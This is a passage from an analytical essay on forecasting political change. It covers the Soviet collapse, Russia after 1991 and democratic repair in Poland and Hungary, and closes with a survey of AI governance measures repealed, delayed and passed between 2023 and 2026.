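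| April 1991 | *The Soviet Cauldron* | Economic crisis, independence movements and anti-communists were breaking down the empire and its system of government |
| Mid-1991 | *Implications of Alternative Soviet Futures* | A revolution would probably sweep the Communist Party from power within five years |

The agencies saw the direction of change by 1989 but underestimated its speed. In August 1991 hard-liners attempted a coup, which collapsed in three days and ended the party's hold on power. The last forecast in the table had a five-year window for this.

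Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in 1991 that the agency's failure to foresee the scale of the Soviet crisis was enormous. Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson (1995), in *The CIA Vindicated*, and Douglas MacEachin (1996), in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, later defended the agency. They used declassified documents to show that analysts had reported the economic slowdown since the 1970s and had warned policymakers that Gorbachev was losing control. MacEachin had run the CIA's Soviet analysis and Berkowitz had worked at the agency, so neither was neutral, but the documents are now public. They support the defence best for 1989 to 1991. In earlier years the analysts mostly described a system that could muddle through, and they put Soviet output at roughly half the American level, which many economists now think was far too high.

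The written record may also understate what analysts suspected. In December 1988 MacEachin told senators that he could not have published a study forecasting upheaval on that scale, and that people would have called for his head if he had.

Academic specialists were probably worse than other observers at foreseeing the Soviet collapse. Seymour Martin Lipset and Gyorgy Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, found that the people who foresaw it were more often politicians, journalists and dissidents than scholars of the Soviet Union. But several of them were wrong about the cause. The dissident Andrei Amalrik, in a 1970 essay, expected a war with China to destroy the Soviet state by the mid-1980s. In 1978 the historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse expected the pressure to come from the growing Muslim population of Central Asia, but the republics there were among the last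 to leave.

Some of the evidence available in 1991 was also misleading. In a March referendum, more than three-quarters of voters across the nine participating republics chose to keep a renewed union. In Ukraine the share was about 70%. On 1 August President George Bush warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism". On 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. A forecaster who relied on the March vote had better data than most forecasters get. Opinion may have moved that far after the attempted coup in August, or people may have been hiding what they thought, as in the threshold model of sudden revolt.

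### Russia after 1991

Boris Yeltsin's Russia held competitive elections, and Western governments saw its setbacks as delays on the way to democracy. In October 1993 Yeltsin ended a stand-off with lawmakers by having tanks shell the parliament building. Later that month US Secretary of State Warren Christopher said in Moscow that the United States did not easily support the suspension of parliaments, but that the times were extraordinary. In December Russia adopted a constitution with a very strong presidency. In April 1996 President Bill Clinton compared Russia's war against separatists in Chechnya to the American Civil War.

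Thomas Carothers, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, described the way of thinking behind such statements in *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002). According to Carothers, governments and aid agencies relied on five assumptions:

- A country moving away from dictatorship is moving towards democracy.
- It does so in stages, from an opening to a breakthrough to consolidation.
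- Elections will push the other reforms along.
- Wealth, history and social structure matter little to the result.
- The country already has a working state.

Carothers counted nearly 100 countries that officials regarded as "transitional", of which fewer than 20 were clearly on their way to a well-functioning democracy. Most of the others had settled in a grey zone. In some, weak parties took turns in power and achieved little, while in others one group dominated so thoroughly that it was unlikely to lose power. In 2001 the American aid agency USAID was still describing the Democratic Republic of Congo as a country in transition to a democratic, free-market society.

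Critics who replied to Carothers mainly disputed who had held the views he attacked. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell pointed out that *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, the 1986 study he wrote with Philippe Schmitter, had described transitions from dictatorship towards an uncertain "something else", with no guarantee of democracy. Gerald Hyman, a USAID official, replied in *Tilting at Straw Men* that people who ran aid programmes did not hold such naive beliefs. Both may be right about what careful people thought, but their replies do little to weaken the count, which implies that a transitional country has about a 20% chance of being a successful democracy within a decade or so. A forecaster who used that figure for Russia in the 1990s would have been far more cautious than Western governments were in public.

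Choosing a reference class remained difficult after Carothers wrote. In *A Normal Country* (2004), Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman compared Russia with other middle-income countries and argued that its corruption, pressure on the press and flawed elections were typical of that group. This was a reasonable correction to a decade of alarm, including failed predictions of a communist or fascist takeover. But that December Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights, moved Russia from "partly free" to "not free".

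The better signals were publicly known facts about power. The government had taken control of the independent television channel NTV in 2001 and arrested the country's richest man, the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003. Russia had held competitive elections for a decade, but no opposition candidate had ever won the presidency from an incumbent, so its rulers had never shown that they would leave after losing. Yeltsin had resigned on the last day of 1999 and handed the office to a chosen successor, Vladimir Putin, a former Soviet secret police officer.

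People who spoke of delays were also extending a trend that was a few years old, and they estimated its slope largely from Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. They were not expecting Russia to return to an earlier democracy.

### Poland since 2023

By 2023 Poland was recovering from a decline. Law and Justice (PiS), a right-wing party, had governed since 2015 and taken control of the Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-member court that can strike down laws. The dispute over the court began when the outgoing parliament elected five new members in its last weeks. PiS refused to recognise any of them and elected five of its own (Szczerbiak 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). The Tribunal ruled that three of the earlier appointments were lawful, so three of the PiS judges held seats that belonged to others. PiS ignored the ruling and had a loyal Tribunal president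 by the end of 2016.

In October 2023 a coalition led by Donald Tusk won 248 of the 460 seats in Poland's lower house and promised to repair the courts. In May 2024, before any of the promised court laws had taken effect, the European Commission ended the disciplinary procedure it had begun against Poland in 2017, saying there was no longer a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law.

The obstacles, and roughly when they would end, were known from the start. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, would be in office until August 2025, and overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the lower house, or 276 votes if everyone attends. The coalition was 28 votes short. Tribunal members serve nine years and PiS had begun filling seats in December 2015, so it would be 2026 before about half the seats fell vacant. Duda stopped the most important reforms without a veto, by asking the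 Tribunal to review the laws on the Tribunal itself and on the council that nominates judges (German Marshall Fund, 2025).

Repair therefore depended on the 2025 presidential election, which the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won by about 51% to 49%. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a new law on the judicial council (The European Conservative, *Nawrocki Vetoes Tusk's Judicial Reform as Poland's Rule-of-Law Clash Deepens*, 2026). He has also rejected 46 judicial nominations and promised to block similar candidates for five years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. At the end of November he vetoed a bill to settle the status of about 3,000 judges whom the PiS-era council had nominated, complaining that it would "divide judges into better and worse" (Notes From Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026).

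The coalition made progress where an ordinary majority was enough. PiS had given parliament the power to choose the council's judicial members. In May 2026 parliament used that power to elect 15 new members, 13 of whom had won a vote among judges (I-CONnect, *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*, 2026). The next parliament can also undo this with an ordinary majority.

The Tribunal was harder to change. From March 2026 parliament elected eight new members, but Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, so they took their oaths in parliament. On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy, and took charge. Riot police kept the two men out, and Nawrocki called the takeover a coup d'état.

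Whether the new leadership is lawful depends partly on whether the meeting on 3 November had a quorum. A general assembly needs two-thirds of the judges, normally ten of 15, but only eight attended, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Korwin-Piotrowska's side leaves out the two suspended leaders and the last judge in a wrongly filled seat, which reduces the total to 12 and makes eight enough. But the suspensions are disputed, and without them eight judges would not be a quorum.

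Supporters have serious legal backing for their view of the old Tribunal, which the EU's Court of Justice found in December 2025 was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, as Verfassungsblog (2025) reports. But the ruling does not make every way of replacing the old leadership legitimate. Szczerbiak sees a risk of two legal systems, with people recognising whichever judges their party supports. On 4 December the new leadership announced plans to clear 1,200 pending cases, according to Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026). If PiS returns to power after the parliamentary election due in 2027, it can refuse to recognise those rulings, as Tusk's government refused to recognise Święczkowski's.

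### Could Hungarians vote Orbán out?

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010. Two-thirds of parliament can amend Hungary's constitution, so Fidesz rewrote it alone, along with the election law, and kept its two-thirds majority in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The opposition parties united before the 2022 election and were only about 5 points behind in the last polls, but they lost by 20. Scheppele (2022) concluded in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* that Orbán could stay in power "indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules.

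In 2024 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party and took over a small party called Tisza, which soon led many polls. Experts were unsure what to make of this. The analyst Gábor Török, a critic of the government, still predicted a narrow Orbán win because of Fidesz's money and experienced candidates, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Analyst Predicts Narrow Victory for Viktor Orbán in 2026*. Daily News Hungary's *Will Orbán win or lose his seat in April?* reported that Polymarket users gave Magyar a 53% chance in January 2026. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

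In *Is This Viktor Orbán's Last Stand?* (Hockenos, 2026), the legal scholar Zoltán Fleck thought Fidesz might leave peacefully but said authoritarian regimes do not usually end through elections. The political analyst András Bíró-Nagy gave a more precise forecast in the same article, and it was closer to what happened. He said Tisza needed to win by at least four points because rural votes counted for more, and that a ten-point win would force Fidesz out.

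On 12 April 2026 Tisza won by 16 points, with 54% of the vote to Fidesz's 38%. It took 71% of the seats.

The doubters had been reasonable. Adjusting a ten-point Tisza lead for the 15-point polling error of 2022 implied that Fidesz would win by five. But that error arose because most voters of Jobbik, a formerly far-right party in the 2022 opposition alliance, had switched to Fidesz. In 2026 the opposition rallied behind a single conservative party, whose leader had spent two years touring villages.

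Many people had also misread the election rules, which favoured Fidesz in two ways. The district map gave Fidesz about ten more seats than the left for the same number of votes, according to a study that Scheppele cites. The system also gave a large bonus to whichever party came first in most districts, and the two advantages were hard to tell apart while Fidesz was ahead. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) describes a tipping point beyond which the bonus passes to a challenger who wins the countryside. Fidesz won 88 of the 106 districts in 2022, and Tisza won 93 in 2026. Scheppele's warning had depended on Orbán's control of the rules, which he still had when he lost.

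### What the two-thirds majority undid

Several experts had warned that Orbán's defeat might not end his system. Four days before the vote, Chatham House's *Can Viktor Orbán lose Hungary's high-stakes election?* (2026) said that a change of government would not mean transformation. Just Security's *Hungary's Election Could End Orbán's Rule* warned that Fidesz's influence over institutions might constrain any successor. These warnings were sound for most possible results, but on the first count Tisza had 138 seats, more than the 133 needed to change the constitution. With six fewer, Magyar would have faced roughly the problem that Tusk faced in Poland.

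By late November Magyar's government, in office since May, had undone a good deal:

| Part of Orbán's system | What had changed |
|---|---|
| President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán loyalist | Parliament ended his term by constitutional amendment in July, and he signed it |
| Constitutional Court | The same amendment removed its president, Péter Polt, by making judges retire at 70 |
| Prosecution | The chief prosecutor resigned, and the government decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office |
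| Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz used to intimidate civic groups | Closed |
| Wealth taken through corruption | A new agency started work on recovering it, which will probably take years |
| Courts and public media | Reforms under way |

This account of Hungary draws on Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026), Carothers's *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026) and Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026). Carothers, a critic of the transition paradigm, was optimistic in September, though he expected a long process. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) is more cautious. After sixteen years of one-party control, loyalists hold many posts, the treasury is empty and young adults remember no other system.

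### Repair with Orbán's own tools

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the amendment in June as rushed and lacking due process, and said that forcing out the president and the head of the top court recalled the Fidesz era. Sulyok complained that parliament was using its power over the constitution against one person and bypassing the Constitutional Court, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The European Conservative's *'Restoring' the Rule of Law* points out that a president's term is meant to outlast a government's so that new governments have to live with their predecessors' choice.

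That article also claims that Fidesz never thought of this when it came to power, which is true only of the presidency. Fidesz used its new constitution to end the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, more than three years early, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Hungary. Fidesz also cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62.

Defenders of the amendment can point to Poland, where three years of working around hostile officials ended with riot police outside a court. *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) describes a trilemma in which a new government's aims of reversing the damage quickly, preventing a populist comeback and respecting constitutional norms conflict. Magyar gave up some respect for constitutional norms to reverse the damage quickly, though every step followed the letter of the constitution.

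One way to tell repair from a new capture is to check whether the new rules also bind the people who wrote them. Joining the European prosecutor's office binds Tisza because it lets an outside body investigate the party's ministers. The new limits on time in office are less convincing. The July amendment limits lawmakers to twelve years, which affects Fidesz's veterans now but will not affect most Tisza members, who first entered parliament in 2026, until 2038.

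The election law is a harder test. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the 2026 result is almost a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into 68% of the seats. If Tisza keeps the law, a swing of just over eight points could give Fidesz a similar bonus at the next election, but giving up the bonus would shrink Tisza's own future majorities. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Scheppele named the election law as one of three urgent reforms, along with the Constitutional Court and judicial checks, and said the next election would be the real test of democracy.

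### Elections and institutions

Poland and Hungary are the closest pair among the four:

| | Poland after October 2023 | Hungary after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of seats | 54% | 71% |
| Share needed to get past the president | 60% to override a veto | 67% to amend the constitution |
| Hostile president | In office, with a term until 2030 | Out within four months of the election |
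| Constitutional court | Disputed takeover after three years | President removed after three months |

Voters in Poland and Hungary replaced their governments in a day, but the institutions stayed as they were. How much the new government could undo depended mostly on whether it had enough seats to get past the officials its predecessor had left behind. The president also mattered. PiS won only 235 seats in 2015, fewer than Tusk's coalition has, but captured the Constitutional Tribunal with a friendly president in office. A forecaster should therefore check whether a new government has enough votes to overcome each particular obstacle.

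Other differences between the two countries complicate the comparison. Tisza governs alone while Tusk leads a coalition, and Magyar's victory was far larger in both votes and seats. Hungary's longer decline should have made repair harder, and it may still do so in institutions that parliament cannot repair by vote, such as newsrooms and the civil service.

Russia also shows, over a longer period, that institutions can outlast rulers. The Communist Party lost power in 1991, but much of the security apparatus survived under new names. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, institutions that had looked permanent collapsed before any national election had removed the government.

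### What the cases cannot prove

People remember these four cases because they were surprising, so, like Kuran's revolutions, they cannot show how often such surprises happen. Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) explains what goes wrong when researchers study only cases with a particular outcome. Geddes found little link between holding down labour unions and growth across a wide set of developing countries, though many had inferred one from a few fast-growing Asian economies.

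Suppose that 90% of the autocracies that collapsed had first shown economic stagnation, elite splits and ethnic unrest, but so had 60% of those that survived. Seeing these signs should then raise the estimated chance of collapse only from 10% to about 14%. The journalist Andres Oppenheimer published *Castro's Final Hour* in 1992, when Cuba had lost its Soviet support and its economy was shrinking fast. Fidel Castro ruled until illness made him step aside in 2006. In Hungary, hopes that a united opposition would beat Orbán in 2022 also rested on polls, scandals and tired voters, but he won.

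Hindsight also changes how people judge evidence. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. Those groups rated the ending they had been given as more likely than people who were given no ending did, and they judged the facts that fitted it as more relevant. Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff then asked students to recall the probabilities they had given before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students tended to remember being more confident than they had been about the events that happened. The tipping point in Hungary's election law is probably easier to see now for the same reason, although the numbers from 2010 had already shown how large the winner's bonus was.

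The Polish and Hungarian outcomes are not final either. Magyar's government is seven months old, and by one disputed count most recent recoveries from democratic breakdown failed within five years. Most of the old forecasts can't be scored because they included no probabilities and often no dates, and phrases such as "perhaps" and "don't count him out" are consistent with either result.

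## AI governance since 2023: what was lost, delayed and gained

Poland and Hungary differed mainly in whether the new government had enough votes to undo its predecessor's work, and rules on artificial intelligence (AI) also differ in how easily they can be undone. A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, while a change to an EU law needs the European Parliament and most member governments. Since 2023 governments have scrapped some AI rules, postponed others and passed several new ones. The fiercest disputes are over frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which only a handful of companies build.

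### Repealed or vetoed

President Joe Biden issued the broadest American AI rules of 2023 by executive order, without a new law. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of its safety tests. It also gave federal agencies many tasks. By July 2024, the White House (2024) reported finished work ranging from advice for makers of classroom software to guidance on AI patents.

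Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending companies' duty to report. Part of the order's purpose returned in 2026. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of safety concerns. Trump signed a new order on 2 June. Under the resulting framework, companies can give the government a model to test up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, the framework is voluntary, and companies can ignore it without penalty.

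California's SB 1047 never took effect. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had passed with fewer than 50. The legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980.

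Colorado lost most of its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Legislators first moved its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original.

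In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a draft directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Postponed

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, and since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

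Those duties were due in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products like machinery and medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Critics replied that companies which had prepared on time gained nothing from doing so.

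The duties are still law and will apply on the new dates unless the EU amends the law again. That would take a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

### Redirected

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test models and develop ways of measuring their risks. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine new models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept much of the institute's testing work, including voluntary tests and the study of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new duties included assessing rival countries' models and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

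Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias. No legislature voted on either change, so a minister could reverse either one. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan draft in the US House would have written existing federal AI programmes into law, so that ending them would have taken another act of Congress.

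### The summits

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States signed a non-binding declaration, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

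None of these texts is binding, so a government can drop its promise without a vote. Countries have still made some progress outside the summits. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, despite American objections to a UN role. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applauded the White House for steps, announced during a state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

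### Gained

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to work on another bill, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in most cases. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's requirement that companies disclose their safety plans, but drops its compulsory outside audits and its shutdown requirement.

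New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated it down from a stricter version that the legislature had passed.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Parliament and the member governments added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which also delayed the Act's main duties.

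The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | Who could restore, change or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Revoked | Any president, by signature |
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | The president can end it by signature; Congress can make it compulsory |
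| SB 1047 | Vetoed | A majority of both houses in California and the governor, or two-thirds without the governor |
| SB 53 | In force | The same, or Congress by overriding state law |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | New York's legislature and governor, or Congress |
| Colorado's AI Act | Replaced by a weaker law | Colorado's legislature and governor, or Congress |
| EU high-risk duties | Start December 2027 and August 2028 | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, on a Commission proposal |
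| EU nudification ban | In force | The same |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with new tasks | The commerce secretary, without a vote |
| Take It Down Act | In force | Congress and the president |

### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress could override several of the state laws at once by passing a federal law that pre-empts them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Since then the administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without a statute.

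Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can abolish state laws this way. No court had settled that by the end of November, but Colorado changed its law anyway, so a state may back down before a court tests the argument.

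Congress has considered two versions of a deal. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

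Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules on child protection, government purchasing and the people who use AI would survive. But the two main state laws on frontier safety, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are mostly about transparency and incidents, so the bill could still affect them. Much would depend on whether "new" excludes obligations in laws already in force.

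On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Someone would then have to decide which laws are stronger, for example when a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but fewer audits. Anthropic's position is closer to the original bill. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports pre-emption for the specific safety functions that a federal law covers and would leave everything else to the states.

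Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If everyone voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favour a light-touch law. The veto could equally result in no federal law, which would leave the state laws in place.

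### Companies that asked for rules

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask it to use them yet.

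Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction of the proposals.

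On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already taken two measures of its own, which it could drop at any time. It runs a 14-day version of the wait, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), and it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

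David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape for their own benefit. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $20 million.

Lawmakers can answer that with an exemption for small companies, as California did. But the exemption could leave out small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, which also worry safety advocates. Nor does it rule out regulatory capture, since rules can favor one large company over another. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. However, a compulsory wait before a new model can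 help to build the next would probably hurt the leader more than companies trying to catch up. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the audits than against the speed limit.

The proposals have persuaded few lawmakers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had already reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed nothing in response.

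### From "hoax" to "robust regulation"

Trump's public position changed several times that autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and claimed that he was a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

On 29 September Trump hosted AI industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It mentions possible future laws but commits nobody to them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei describes the accord as "a start", while Sacks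 presents it as the companies accepting responsibility. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the chairman of the FTC is to lead it with him. Its members are to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump created the task force without Congress and can dissolve it the same way. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as the country did not fall far behind China.

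Then, on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies quote his next remark differently. In Bloomberg's version, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". AFP's version, in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has "globalist regulation".

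The difference matters for forecasting a federal law because a president can reject international rules and still sign domestic ones. AFP's wording fits the audience and what Kratsios had said in New Delhi. But both agencies report that the president also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so Amodei has little reason for encouragement even if the milder version is right. Neither the "hoax" post nor the speech changed federal law on frontier models.

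### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until Congress acts, companies set some of the limits on military AI through their contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

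Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the government had applied it under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2 to 1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control over how its model behaves after delivery.

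Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree. The Supreme Court could also take the case if four justices voted to hear it, and the Pentagon could withdraw the designation at any time. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

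### What people predicted

Few people who made predictions about AI governance between 2023 and 2025 gave probabilities, so we can't calculate Brier scores, but we can still compare the predictions with events. Several came true because the people who made them could carry them out. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Governor Newsom's promise of another AI bill also depended on the California legislature, but it had already passed a stricter one.

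Politicians who needed more support from others were less able to deliver what they predicted. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, expected broad AI legislation to take months. In May 2024 his working group published a road map that called for $32 billion a year in research spending but included no comprehensive bill, and Congress has still not passed one. In July 2025 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, rejected calls to delay the AI Act, saying "there is no stop the clock", but the Commission proposed a delay that November.

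Forecasts that AI governance would falter were partly right. In January 2024 the consultancy Eurasia Group forecast that regulatory efforts would fall short that year. The EU adopted the AI Act in May, but Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September. A year later Eurasia Group predicted lighter regulation and weaker international cooperation. That fits the revocation of Biden's AI executive order, the split at the Paris summit and the European Commission's proposed delay to parts of the AI Act, but not SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025.

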